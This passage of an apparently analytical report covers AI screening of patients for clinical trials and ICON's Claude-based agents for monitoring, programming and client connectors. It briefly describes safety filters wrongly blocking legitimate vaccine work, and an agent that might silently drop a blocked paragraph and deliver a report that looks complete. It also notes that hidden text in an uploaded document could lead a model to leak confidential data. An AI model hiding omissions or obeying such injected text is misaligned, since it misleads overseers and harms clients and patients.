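3. For each question, the software finds relevant passages in doctors' notes and letters, which contain details that the codes leave out.
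4. A language model marks each criterion as met, not met or unknown, and cites the passage it relied on.
5. The software combines the answers into a score and ranks the patients.
6. A nurse checks the best matches, a doctor confirms them, and someone asks the patients for consent.

Splitting the eligibility criteria matters because long ones cause more errors. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* (Claessens, Simon and colleagues, 2026) found that language models disagreed with doctors more often as the criteria got longer.

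Hospitals also have to decide how to handle missing information. If the software rejects every patient with a missing test result, it will lose people who could have qualified after a simple blood test. Claessens and colleagues treated such patients as potentially eligible and left the final check to staff. In an oncology study described by CancerNetwork, missing structured data accounted for 28% of matching errors, and ambiguous or negated wording for another 18%. A note that a patient has "no history of heart attack" contains the same key words as a note that the patient has had one.

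### The heart failure trial

The best evidence that AI prescreening can raise enrolment is a randomised trial that Ozan Unlu and colleagues published in JAMA in February 2025. They worked at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital system that was recruiting for a heart failure trial, COPILOT-HF. A database query first identified possible candidates, according to Decentrialz's registry entry for the study, *Manual Versus AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Screening Using Large-Language Models*. The researchers then randomly assigned 4,476 patients to AI-assisted or manual screening.

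In the AI group, a tool named RECTIFIER checked the notes against the main eligibility criteria, and staff briefly reviewed only the charts it had passed. In the other group, staff read the charts themselves. Screening ran for a set period. Callers then phoned the eligible patients and invited them to join, without knowing which method had found them. The counts come from Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, and the eligibility rates from Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*.

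| | AI-assisted | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 | 19 |
| Share of eligible patients who enrolled | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The researchers assigned patients at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of eligible people. Staff in the manual group must therefore have overlooked many of them or run out of time. A hospital with enough staff to read every chart would gain less from the software.

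Unlu said that AI could almost halve the time a trial needs to complete enrolment. That is possible, but only 54 patients enrolled, so the true increase in the enrolment rate could plausibly be as small as 5% or as large as threefold. Faster screening also doesn't increase the number of eligible patients, so a hospital with 21 eligible kidney patients would find them sooner and then have nobody left to invite. Unlu and two senior colleagues own shares in the company AIwithCare, which gives them a financial interest in the result.

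COPILOT-HF was also easier to join than most drug trials. It compared two ways of remotely helping patients get the recommended heart failure medicines, according to *Rationale and Design of the Cooperative Program for ImpLementation of Optimal Therapy*. The kidney trial requires two years of blood tests and gives patients an even chance of receiving a placebo, so a smaller share of those eligible may agree to join.

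### From TrialGPT to newer systems

Much of the later work builds on TrialGPT, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published in 2024. TrialGPT starts with one patient and looks for suitable trials. It found more than 90% of the relevant trials while narrowing the search to under 6% of the collection, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that it also cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study and judged 87.3% of individual criteria correctly. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, TrialGPT would judge every criterion correctly for only 26% of patients when a trial has ten criteria.

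Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, tested its successor, TrialGPT 2.0, at a Chicago hospital where a board of specialists recommends trials for people with cancer. From February to July 2026, the system and the hospital's reviewers searched separately for trials for the same 27 patients. The board chose 54 trials. The system alone had found 37 of them, the reviewers alone had found 9, and both had found the other 8. The number of patients with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21.

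The doctors had to sort through 339 suggestions. They judged that 282 were trials the patient could join but shouldn't prioritise, often because another treatment looked better or the patient was too frail. The system also applied some rules too literally. It excluded one patient from a trial of first treatments because of earlier chemotherapy, which doctors had given after mistaking the lung tumour for the spread of a different cancer. Fang and colleagues did not measure how many patients enrolled.

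In another test, on 126 invented patients each written to fit a particular trial, TrialGPT 2.0 listed the intended trial among its top ten 70% of the time, compared with 43% for ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking used on its own. The test did not include Claude, but the gap suggests that ICON should build the full search procedure around Claude instead of having nurses paste notes into a chat window.

ICON instead has one trial and needs to find many patients for it. Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted the original TrialGPT for this task at a hospital in San Antonio. Of 149 patients, 11 were eligible for a trial in psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. The software found nine of them and wrongly judged three others eligible. A coordinator who screened a shortlist containing all 11 identified only four of them as eligible.

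Eleven patients are too few for a precise estimate of the software's detection rate, which could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. The software also made a mistake that would be dangerous in the kidney trial. It judged a patient eligible despite a recently worsened heart condition, which the protocol excluded for safety.

The results for Claude are older. Claessens and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, on 341 patient-trial pairs at a French cancer centre. It recognised 83.3% of the eligible pairs, about the same as GPT-4.5, while a small model from the French company Mistral recognised 92.2%. A model that accepted every patient would score 100% on this measure, so the higher score doesn't show that Mistral's model is the best. ICON would need to repeat the test with the version of Claude it plans to use.

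### When AI saves staff time

Studies disagree about whether AI makes screening faster, mainly because they measured different parts of the work. Fang and colleagues had doctors judge nine cancer trials for each of 100 patients. With the software's help, the average time per patient fell from 130 seconds to 58, not counting time spent reading the patient's history. The doctors were about equally accurate with and without help, but they recommended a clearly unsuitable trial once with help and 14 times without it.

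A randomised study of cancer records found that staff took about 37 and a half minutes to complete a chart review with or without AI. With AI, the share of charts they judged correctly rose from 71.1% to 76.5%, and some of the largest improvements were for tumour markers and cancer stage. AI alone was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. The software company Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

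A hospital therefore saves the most time when the software lets staff skip charts, as in the heart failure trial. If a nurse still has to read every chart, AI may make the decisions more accurate without saving much time.

### What happens with 10,000 records

Suppose the kidney trial's hospitals search 10,000 patients' records, and 200 of those patients (2%) are eligible. The software finds 90% of eligible patients (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of ineligible ones (its specificity). It therefore finds 180 eligible patients and misses 20. It also passes 490 of the 9,800 ineligible patients, so staff have to review 670 charts.

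Syed and colleagues reported that manual review takes an average of 20 minutes a chart. At that rate, reading 670 charts takes about 223 hours, and reading all 10,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, which few hospitals have the staff time for. A hospital could more realistically spend the same 223 hours reading 670 charts chosen at random, but those would contain about 13 eligible patients instead of 180.

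The table shows how the result changes with the software's accuracy.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Charts to review | Eligible patients found | Eligible patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 670 | 180 | 20 |
| 95% | 90% | 1,170 | 190 | 10 |
| 80% | 95% | 650 | 160 | 40 |
| 81.8% | 97.8% | about 380 | 164 | 36 |

The 80% row may be closer to current practice than the 90% row. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found a pooled sensitivity of 80% for tools that pick out eligibility details in patients' records. The last row uses the San Antonio results.

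In San Antonio, 75% of the patients the software marked as eligible were actually eligible. With the same accuracy, that share would fall to 43% in the kidney example, because 2% of those patients are eligible, compared with 7% in San Antonio. ICON should therefore ask vendors what share of the patients in their tests were eligible.

A more lenient setting may not be worthwhile. The setting in the second row finds ten more eligible patients than the one in the first, but it adds 500 charts to read, or about 17 hours for each extra patient. The extra reading could make sense for a rare disease, but probably not for a common one if the hospital has other records to search.

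The table also assumes that staff recognise every eligible patient the software finds. If they did as badly as the San Antonio coordinator, they would keep only about 65 of the 180. Showing staff the relevant passage for each criterion should help, because they can check it without searching the whole chart.

### Why a match may not lead to enrolment

In the heart failure trial, only 7.6% of the eligible patients found with AI enrolled. At that rate, about 14 of the 180 kidney patients would enroll. Software that also found the other 20 eligible patients would add one or two participants, while doubling the enrollment rate would add about 14.

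Some reports of AI screening leave out how many candidates enrolled. The ASCO Post's *LLM Tool Significantly Reduces Participant Screening Burdens, Improves Enrollment* describes a rare blood cancer trial at Cleveland Clinic. Software narrowed 4.7 million records to 904 people with the disease and found 22 candidates within a week, and 50 before the trial closed. Staff confirmed that all the candidates were eligible. Using their usual methods, staff had prescreened nine patients and enrolled four in a year. Despite its title, the article doesn't give the number of AI-identified candidates who enrolled. Ophthalmology Times reported a more useful result, though from only one retina practice, where AI chart screening increased the number of patients randomised by 37.5%.

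A much larger study found no clear benefit. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (Mazor, Farhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 20,707 patients at Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. For two-thirds of the patients, AI models checked new scan reports for signs that the cancer was growing and the patient would soon need a different treatment. The system then emailed the patient's doctor a list of trials that matched the tumour's genes. In this group, 2.20% of patients enrolled in a trial, compared with 2.03% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

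The AI's timing was reasonable. Doctors answered only 12% of the emails, but in 83% of survey replies they agreed that the patient was likely to change treatment soon or had just done so. For half of the patients in the email group, a research assistant checked the emails before they went out and withheld 23% of them, often because the patient had uncontrolled brain tumours or no measurable disease. The extra check didn't raise enrolment either.

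*From matching to facilitation* (Yaacov, Levi and Peled, 2026) goes too far in concluding from this trial that matching accuracy is no longer a primary bottleneck. The emails matched patients to trials by their tumours' genes and left the doctor to check most of the other eligibility rules. The result is also compatible with an increase in enrolment of more than a quarter, which a sponsor would welcome.

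Yaacov and colleagues' argument that somebody has to act on a match is better supported. In the heart failure trial, research staff phoned the patients, while at Dana-Farber the next step depended on a busy oncologist who had received an email.

Alerts inside the medical record have a similar weakness. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, Chen, Higgins and colleagues (2026) used a simple rule rather than a language model to find patients for a trial of fluid restriction at a London hospital. The system showed doctors 1,191 alerts about 145 eligible admissions. Doctors enrolled 23 patients and declined to enrol 28. For the other 94, nobody decided within the 48-hour limit. On days when doctors saw one of these alerts, they typically also saw 28 unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues considered the recruitment rate comparable to that of conventional trials in acute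 care, and they had no dedicated research team. But ICON would gain less from more alerts than from a nurse who has time to call patients.

Consent takes time too. Yaacov and colleagues put a typical consent discussion at 60 to 90 minutes, while a clinic appointment lasts 15 to 20. If all 180 eligible kidney patients had this discussion, it would take 180 to 270 hours in total, about as long as reviewing the charts. A hospital that buys screening software without adding staff may therefore just shift the delay from chart review to consent.

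Some patients also refuse because they fear being assigned a placebo, prefer a treatment their doctor already knows, or can't manage the travel. Someone who lives two hours from the hospital would spend about 32 hours traveling for eight follow-up visits. Yaacov and colleagues suggest recording why patients decline. If many refuse because of distance, the sponsor could pay for transport or arrange blood tests closer to home, which might add more participants than a better matching model.

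Competing trials can make a correct match useless. Kenneth Kehl, an oncologist at Dana-Farber who worked on the email study, told The ASCO Post that there is generally no central, reliable source showing which trials have places for which patients. ICON could help by keeping this information current for its own trials, so nurses don't call patients about a group that has already closed.

### Who can search the records

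The simplest arrangement would be for the hospital to run the search. ICON could supply the kidney trial's criteria, already split into questions, and receive only the number of likely matches. The hospital would keep the names and contact the patients itself. The planned connection between ICON and Advarra covers software for managing trials, so it wouldn't by itself give ICON access to the hospitals' general medical records.

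Syed and colleagues protected privacy by running a small open model on the hospital's own computers, so no notes left the institution. Hospitals can't do this with Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model for download. They would have to use Claude through a cloud service that meets their privacy rules and their country's data-protection law. Fang and colleagues ran TrialGPT 2.0 in a secure cloud. The tool's web version doesn't require names or other identifying details, and it deletes what users enter within 24 hours.

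Removing identifying details can also remove information the search needs. Software can't apply a rule about heart attacks in the past 90 days if it can't tell how long ago the heart attack happened. Claessens and colleagues solved this by changing the dates in each report but keeping the intervals between them. For real recruitment, the hospital would also need a secure key linking each match back to a patient.

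### Patients the software is more likely to miss

Prescreening errors tend to affect under-represented groups more, according to Winship Cancer Institute, because their records are more often incomplete or spread across several health systems. Overall sensitivity can hide this difference. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 kidney patients have scattered records, and the software finds 70% of the eligible people among them but 90% among everyone else. It still finds 86% of eligible patients overall, but patients with scattered records make up only 16% of those it finds, instead of 20%.

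Mass General Brigham reported no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through AI and those enrolled through manual screening. This is mildly reassuring, but with 54 enrolled patients the researchers could have detected only large differences. The systems may also perform unequally across languages. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that developers have built and tested most of them on English-language records. The kidney trial will recruit in a dozen countries.

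Missed patients are hard to find by checking rejected charts at random. In the 10,000-record example, the software rejects 9,330 people, of whom only 20 are eligible. A nurse who read 500 of those charts would spend about 167 hours and find about one missed patient. Reading the charts that scored just below the cut-off would be more efficient, since both of the patients missed in San Antonio were in that range. To compare groups, each hospital needs a test set of patients whose eligibility doctors have already judged, with enough eligible people from each group and records in the language its staff use.

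## Giving Claude to ICON's staff and clients

Hospital staff search the medical records and talk to patients. ICON's employees do much of the other work on a trial, such as checking on sites, writing reports and turning raw data into files for regulators. ICON wants the agents in Orbis to help its employees with these jobs.

### How Orbis works

ICON describes three functions of Orbis: retrieval, drafting and task execution. For retrieval, the software searches ICON's documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. One agent answers questions about ICON's procedures, which are kept in a document system called Veeva Vault. A monitor on the kidney trial could ask how soon a hospital must report a patient's admission, and get a deadline with a link to the procedure. The monitor would still need to open the link to check the deadline, because the search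 might have found an old version of the procedure, or ICON's general rule when the sponsor has a stricter one.

Orbis also writes first drafts of drug safety reports, site contracts and statistical code. Its third function is handling routine steps such as filing a document, updating a task's status and passing work to the next person. Mistakes in these steps can be harder to notice than mistakes in a draft, which someone has to read before using. For example, a misfiled safety letter may stay in the wrong folder until an inspector asks for it.

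ICON promises that its experts "review, validate, and finalise every output". That is plausible for contracts and reports, but automatic filing saves little time if an employee checks every file. ICON probably means the promise more loosely for small steps like filing.

Employees can use Orbis by itself or inside ICON's existing systems, such as FIRECREST, its platform for training and supporting sites.

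### Where Claude fits beside Microsoft's tools

Under the June agreement, Microsoft supplies most of the technology around Claude. ICON will use Microsoft Fabric to connect and standardise its data, and Microsoft Foundry to build and run agents. Copilot helps employees with ordinary office work. Claude will do the reading, reasoning and writing inside the trial agents.

Claude's answers will depend on the data Fabric supplies. A manager might ask which of the kidney trial's hospitals have fallen behind. If one ICON system counts patients when they consent and another counts them after tests confirm they are eligible, the same hospital may have 12 patients in one and eight in the other. Claude could easily choose the wrong number, since both look plausible. A better model can't replace agreement on one definition for each such term. Balfe told analysts that the Microsoft work includes agreeing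 on these definitions, as part of a "unified ontology".

Microsoft has offered Claude through Foundry since November 2025, so ICON could run Claude on the same service as its other agents.

### A Claude product for each group of staff

Developers get Claude Code, an agent that reads a software project, edits its files, runs tests and fixes the errors it finds. The developer decides which commands it may run without asking. One suitable task would be to write a program that imports enrolment counts from Advarra's hospital systems into Orbis, and to test what happens when a hospital enters the same patient twice. Claude Code should do this on a copy of the database filled with invented patients, because a wrong command in the live system could alter trial data.

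Knowledge teams get the general Claude application, where they can ask questions, upload documents, search connected sources and draft text. They could use it to write the kidney trial's consent form. IQVIA's *From AI pilots to real impact* (2026) presents consent forms as a good use of agents because writing them otherwise requires intensive manual review of the protocol. Claude would put the visit schedule into plain language, explaining that participants give blood every three months for two years, and would state that they have an even chance of receiving a placebo. The writer should check the form's list of risks against the protocol, since a missing risk can be hard to notice from the form alone.

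ICON favours keeping writers in charge of such documents, as the title of its *Why augmentation, not automation, is the better approach to intelligent medical writing* (2026) makes clear. But every employee is getting Copilot, which can also draft consent forms. ICON may pay twice for the same help unless it tells its staff which assistant to use for which job.

Scientific and clinical teams get Claude Science, Anthropic's research application. In the kidney trial, an ICON laboratory could measure 50 proteins in patients' blood at the start and after three months. A scientist could then use Claude Science to look for proteins that change in patients whose kidney function stabilises. Even if none of the 50 is connected to stabilising kidney function, two or three will pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the scientist would have to confirm any finding in other patients. The scientist should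 also keep the list of who received the pill out of Claude Science during the trial, because the staff are not supposed to know.

Employees need training as well as software licences to notice such problems. ICON has an AI literacy programme and a network of "AI Champions", employees who look for useful applications in their own departments.

### A monitor prepares a site visit with Meridian

Monitors, whom the industry calls clinical research associates (CRAs), do what Balfe called "tons and tons of paperwork" before each visit to a hospital. ICON wants its Meridian agents to reduce that paperwork.

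According to AllMind AI's transcript, Balfe said that Meridian gives each monitor a customised home page that takes account of their workload and the documents they may open. It points out risks, helps to draft documents and advises how long the visit should last and whether a colleague should come along. For a hospital with eight patients in the kidney trial, the preparation might go like this:

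1. The monitor opens the home page and selects next week's visit.
2. Meridian collects the last visit report, unanswered data questions, recent laboratory results and the hospital's staff list.
3. It flags three problems. One patient had a high potassium result with no repeat test on record, two blood samples were late, and a new nurse does not appear in the training log.
4. It estimates two hours of record checks for each patient, or 16 hours in total, and suggests a two-day visit.
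5. It drafts a letter that tells the hospital which records to have ready.
6. The monitor opens the sources behind each warning, phones the hospital about the potassium result without waiting for the visit, corrects the letter and sends it.

The sixth step shows why Meridian needs to rank the problems it lists by danger. A dangerously high potassium level is more urgent than a late sample, which can wait a week. Meridian also can't flag anything that the hospital recorded only on paper or never wrote down, so the monitor still has to ask the nurse what has changed.

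Some of this help already exists. ICON's *Clinical monitoring* describes an older visit app that brings together visit plans, site documents and risk insights, even offline. In March 2025, ICON also began using Medidata's Clinical Data Studio, which Medidata (2025) promoted partly for its AI-based risk assessment of sites. Claude would probably contribute mainly by reading long reports and writing the letters, while existing software continues to calculate the risk scores.

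Other companies sell similar agents. Medable's *CRA Agent* estimates that such software can take on up to 90% of monitors' daily "tactical and administrative work", such as sending reminders, tracking replies and updating systems. This is a vendor's estimate, and it covers only part of a monitor's job. If a monitor spends half the week on such tasks, automating 90% of them would free 45% of the week. The monitor would still need to travel and compare the hospital's records with the trial data.

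### A programmer turns a specification into code

Hospitals record trial data in many forms, but regulators need it in a consistent one. The FDA's format is the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), which sets the tables, column names and codes. SDTM has a separate table, called a domain, for each kind of data, such as laboratory results or side effects. Programmers write code that converts the hospitals' entries into this format, following a specification for each column.

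The kidney trial needs this for creatinine, a waste product in the blood that doctors use to estimate kidney function. One result might go through these conversions:

| Hospital's entry | Instruction in the specification | Result in SDTM |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Use the standard test code | LBTESTCD = CREAT |
| 1.5 mg/dL | Keep the original value and unit | LBORRES = 1.5; LBORRESU = mg/dL |
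| 1.5 mg/dL | Multiply by 88.4 to get µmol/L | LBSTRESN = 132.6; LBSTRESU = umol/L |
| 3 March 2027 | Write the year first | LBDTC = 2027-03-03 |

ICON's Orbis CodeGen agent is meant to turn such specifications into "production-ready code". The programmer would give it the approved specification, the structure of the hospitals' data and ICON's standard templates. CodeGen would then draft a program in SAS or R, the two languages ICON uses for this work. The programmer would run it on sample data, check that no patients are missing, examine unusual results and correct the code. After a second check, the program could run on the real data.

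Many mistakes are easy to find. If the code fails to convert the units from American hospitals, their patients will appear to have almost no creatinine in their blood. A wrong baseline is harder to spot, because the program runs without an error message and every number looks reasonable. SDTM marks the last result before a patient's first dose as the baseline, and statisticians often measure later changes from that value. Suppose a patient had a creatinine level of 140 µmol/L at screening, 150 on the day of the first dose, just before taking it, and 156 a year later. The correct rise is 6, but code that marks the screening result will make it 16.

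A vague specification makes this worse. If it requires "the baseline result" without defining that term, CodeGen has to guess, whereas an experienced programmer might ask the statistician. ICON could tell the agent to list every ambiguous instruction before writing any code.

Standard trials should benefit most. *WorkBench*, ICON's product page for its programming software, lists the overlap with customers' own standards as 50% or more, so programmers can reuse much of their earlier work. It also advertises savings of over 40% on the SDTM domains that use AI. ICON's SDTM agents have been in production since February, according to Edgeman, so Claude would have to improve on them, which is harder than improving on a programmer working without AI.

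Maripally writes in *From Automation to Audit-Readiness* that language models add value mainly in early code development and in drafting documentation. That seems right, since a first draft saves typing but checking it still takes time. AI may speed up part of the checking too. SAS and the testing company SGS are developing agents that compare code with a trial's statistical analysis plan and correct programming mistakes before people review the code. But a bad specification can mislead both an agent that writes the code and another that reviews it.

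### How clients would reach ICON from inside Claude

ICON has not published a design for "ecosystem integration", its plan to let clients consult its knowledge from inside Claude, but Claude usually reaches outside data through connectors. Most of these use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. With an ICON connector, a question about the kidney trial would take this route:

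1. The sponsor's administrator turns on the connector and chooses who can use it.
2. A planner signs in to ICON, which links the planner's requests to an account with specific permissions.
3. The planner asks which Polish hospitals could recruit patients with chronic kidney disease. Claude selects a site-search tool from those that ICON offers and sends it the country, disease and main eligibility rules.
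4. ICON's server checks the planner's permissions, runs the search and returns the results that the planner may see.
5. Claude combines those results with the sponsor's draft protocol and writes an answer.

ICON's server has to enforce the permissions. Sending Claude all the data with an instruction to keep some of it secret would be much less safe, because a clever question, or hidden text in an uploaded document, could lead the model to reveal the secret data.

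ICON can fairly easily keep one sponsor's protocols and contracts from another by storing them separately. IQVIA includes "containerizing" data among the safeguards for its own AI tools. But separate storage can't fully protect sponsors' data in OneSearch, whose rankings are useful because they combine many sponsors' trials.

Even an average can reveal a rival's confidential figures. Suppose ICON tells the planner that a hospital has run three kidney trials and enrolled an average of six patients in each. The planner's company ran two of them and knows they enrolled three and five patients. The three trials enrolled 18 in total, so the rival's trial must have enrolled ten. ICON could prevent this by leaving the client's own trials out of the average and showing an average only when it covers several other sponsors. Clients would then get no figures for many small hospitals.

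A sponsor can also reveal secrets through its questions. If it asks about hospitals treating a rare kidney mutation, it tells ICON, which also works for its competitors, what it may be developing. The request also passes through Anthropic's systems. ICON has an AI Governance Committee and promises to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, but a sponsor should ask for specific terms on who can read its questions and how long ICON and Anthropic keep them.

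### What ICON gains and risks

Balfe told analysts that ICON wants to "monetize our existing data assets", and the connector is an obvious way to do it. It could also involve ICON early in trial planning, since a biotechnology company that uses ICON's data to compare countries may be more likely to hire ICON for the trial.

A new client may also take ICON's list of 120 hospitals to a cheaper CRO. An agent makes this easier because it could send thousands of questions overnight and rebuild much of the ranking from the answers. ICON could limit the number of requests. It could also show a new client how many suitable hospitals a country has, but name them only under a contract.

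ICON will also depend on a product that Anthropic controls. Medidata's feasibility customers have been able to use their data in Claude since January, so a sponsor might have both companies' connectors. When its planner asks about Polish hospitals, Claude may use Medidata's tool, ICON's or both. A small change in how Claude selects tools could affect how often clients see ICON's work. If Claude misstates a figure from ICON, the client may well blame ICON, though a link to the original result would let the planner check the figure.

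These risks seem worth taking, because sponsors that already work in Claude will want their data there, and if ICON didn't provide it, they would use Medidata's figures instead.

### What competitors are doing

IQVIA, ICON's largest competitor, chose a different partner, the chipmaker Nvidia. Shah's *IQVIA and NVIDIA Harmonize to Accelerate Clinical Research and Commercialization* describes "orchestrator" agents that the two companies developed, including one for starting trials. An orchestrator divides a job among more specialised agents and collects their results. IQVIA has also described an agent platform that lets monitors query its analytics in ordinary language, much like part of Meridian.

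ICON therefore can't expect a lasting lead just from having agents, or from using Claude, which Anthropic also sells to other companies. Balfe came close to acknowledging this when he said that ICON would combine outside technology with its own expertise and data. According to the press release, ICON will also work closely with Anthropic's life sciences research team, which could give it earlier help with new models. Neither company described this work as exclusive.

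### Choosing a model for each task

ICON can use different models for different tasks. A small, cheap model can probably file documents, while protocol design may justify the strongest one available. ICON has also kept access to models from other companies, which gives it some bargaining power and a backup during an outage. But ICON has to test each additional model, so using the cheapest one for a minor task may not be worth the extra work.

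Balfe complains about companies that burn "way too many tokens." Suppose Meridian processes 300,000 tokens to prepare one visit, at $5 per million, for a total of $1.50. If a monitor's time costs ICON $75 an hour, saving 72 seconds of it covers the cost of the tokens. At such prices, an expensive model is a good purchase if it saves an hour of work, and the waste comes from agents that produce summaries nobody reads.

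Biology safeguards could also affect the choice. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run filters on its most capable models to block help with biological weapons. These filters can also block legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may ask similar questions about how a virus spreads between cells.

Most of the kidney trial should be unaffected, since contracts, creatinine results and visit letters have nothing to do with weapons. The risk is higher elsewhere in ICON's business. ICON lists infectious diseases, vaccines, and cell and gene therapies among its fields, and some gene therapies use modified viruses.

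Even rare errors could interrupt long tasks. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks one in 200 requests in a vaccine trial, and an agent makes 40 requests to draft a safety report. If the errors are independent, about 18% of reports would be blocked at least once. An employee using a chat window would notice the refusal and rephrase the question. An agent might leave out the paragraph and deliver a report that looks complete, which could hide a side effect.

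ICON should therefore make its agents stop at every refusal and report it. Before using Claude on a vaccine trial, ICON could run a few hundred ordinary questions from earlier vaccine trials through Claude and count how many the filter blocks. Anthropic can exempt vetted organisations from the filter, and ICON is a plausible candidate. Without an exemption, ICON could send the blocked work to a specialist or to another approved model. Switching the whole company to a model with weaker safeguards would be excessive if only a few teams have the problem.

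### Who keeps the savings

A CRO that charges for its employees' time loses revenue when software shortens the work. Suppose a sponsor hires ICON for 10,000 hours of programming at $100 an hour, and each hour costs ICON $75. AI reduces the work to 8,000 hours, and the software costs $20,000. The table shows three ways to set the price, including gain-sharing, in which ICON and the sponsor split the savings.

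| Arrangement | Sponsor pays | ICON's cost | ICON's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $250,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | $800,000 | $620,000 | $180,000 |
| Fixed price, with AI | $1,000,000 | $620,000 | $380,000 |
| Gain-sharing, with AI | $935,000 | $620,000 | $315,000 |

Under hourly pricing, ICON's profit falls by 28% when it buys the software. Under a fixed price, it keeps the entire saving, at least until the next contract. In the gain-sharing row, ICON's costs fall by $130,000 and it passes half of that on to the sponsor.

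The sponsor would save most under hourly pricing, but an hourly contract gives ICON little reason to adopt the software. A sponsor may therefore reasonably agree to share the savings, preferring a certain $65,000 to a possible $200,000.

The loss under hourly pricing also depends on how busy ICON is. If it can sell the 2,000 freed hours to another client at the same rate, it earns $50,000 more and is only $20,000 short, which is the cost of the software. Gain-sharing therefore matters more to ICON when demand is weak. ICON won a record $3.15 billion of net new business in the third quarter of 2026, so it may well have other work for many of these employees.

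Balfe said in October that clients were talking more about outcomes, speed and predictability and less about labour rates alone. Edgeman reported that Balfe wants gain-sharing with some clients, particularly those that have chosen ICON as a preferred partner. That makes sense, because the two sides have to agree on how many hours the work would have taken without AI, and companies that have run many trials together have better records for estimating this. A first-time client has more reason to suspect that ICON's estimate is too high.

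Part of ICON's business may be moving the other way. Many sponsors hire a CRO's staff for a single function, such as monitoring or programming, and usually pay for the time or the number of people. In July, Balfe said that ICON's fees from these arrangements were growing faster than its fees from running whole trials. ICON could therefore end up with better AI tools and more contracts that pay it less when those tools save staff time.

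Gain-sharing won't protect ICON's profits forever. Once several CROs have similar software, they will cut prices to win contracts, and sponsors will get most of the savings whatever type of contract they sign.

### What ICON has said about jobs

ICON has not announced any job cuts because of Claude. In both the Microsoft and Anthropic announcements, it said AI would automate repetitive work and its employees would move to "higher-value" work. The Orbis product page advertises "Scale without adding headcount" to clients. The two statements are compatible if ICON's business grows, because the same employees could handle more trials.

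The growth ICON needs to keep everyone busy depends on how many hours AI saves. If AI cut the hours for every task by 20%, ICON would need 25% more work. Balfe said in October that mid-single-digit revenue growth was a reasonable possibility for 2027. ICON could do 5% more work without extra staff if AI saved just under 5% of hours across the company. The savings ICON has reported so far are much larger, but they apply to particular tasks.

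ICON's headcount shows little sign of an effect yet. The company had about 40,100 employees at the end of 2025 and 40,200 six months later. Nigel Clerkin, the chief financial officer, told analysts in July that ICON was "constantly adjusting our resourcing" and that its cost measures would have a greater effect in the second half of the year. He did not connect these measures with AI.

ICON's executives have been clearer about which work they want people to keep. Applied Clinical Trials' *ICON Selects Microsoft as Preferred Technology Partner to Scale Agentic AI Platform* (2026) quotes Brian Mallon, who runs ICON's site and patient services, calling clinical research "a profoundly human endeavor". Mallon wants AI to reduce administrative work without replacing clinical judgment or the relationship between doctors and patients.

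That division of work could deprive new employees of training even if ICON dismisses nobody. A junior monitor learns to recognize a troubled site partly by reading its old reports before a visit, and a junior programmer learns SDTM by writing simple conversions. If Meridian and CodeGen do these tasks, ICON will need another way to train the people who are supposed to catch the agents' mistakes. It could have trainees prepare for some visits and write some programs themselves, then compare their work with the agents'.

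## Checking the output and meeting the rules

Some mistakes by ICON's agents would waste a few minutes, and others could endanger patients. If ICON checked every output equally, it would spend too much time on harmless errors and too little on dangerous ones. The table sorts four outputs from the kidney trial by the harm an error could cause.

| Output | Possible error | Likely harm | Suitable check |
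|---|---|---|---|
| Email about a site visit | Clumsy wording | Brief confusion | The sender reads it |
| Site ranking | A hospital with few eligible patients ranks high | Wasted start-up costs and slower enrolment | Local staff review the list, and ICON later compares ranks with enrolment |
| Dataset code | Wrong baseline for kidney function | A wrong trial result | A second programmer writes the code independently |
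| Safety report | A serious side effect is missing | Patients keep taking a harmful dose | A specialist compares the report with the original records, and a separate program counts the serious events |

The type of document doesn't always show how much harm an error could cause. An email that tells a hospital how to handle a dangerous potassium result needs a doctor's approval. A letter to an inspector also needs more care than most letters. EMWA's *News Summary July 2026* (2026), a bulletin for medical writers, reports that inspectors at the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, have received AI-assisted replies that cited MHRA guidance that doesn't exist.

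ICON should also check more carefully where nobody is likely to notice a mistake later. If a hospital is ranked too high, ICON will notice within months because the hospital enrols few patients, but a wrong baseline could go unnoticed until after the FDA has the results.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US regulator's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (FDA, January 2025) proposes a way to judge AI used in drug submissions to produce information or data about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Sponsors would have to show that a model is credible for a particular use, so evidence that Claude writes good code wouldn't show that it can assess side effects.

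The guidance is still a draft, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, although the agency's drug centre had already handled more than 500 submissions with AI components by 2023. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

The final version may take a while. On the day ICON announced its agreement with Anthropic, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, the draft's named contact at the drug centre, said it was unclear who now led the agency's AI work. Readers looking for the final version may also need to search for "super intelligence", the term the FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

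### Which ICON capabilities the draft covers

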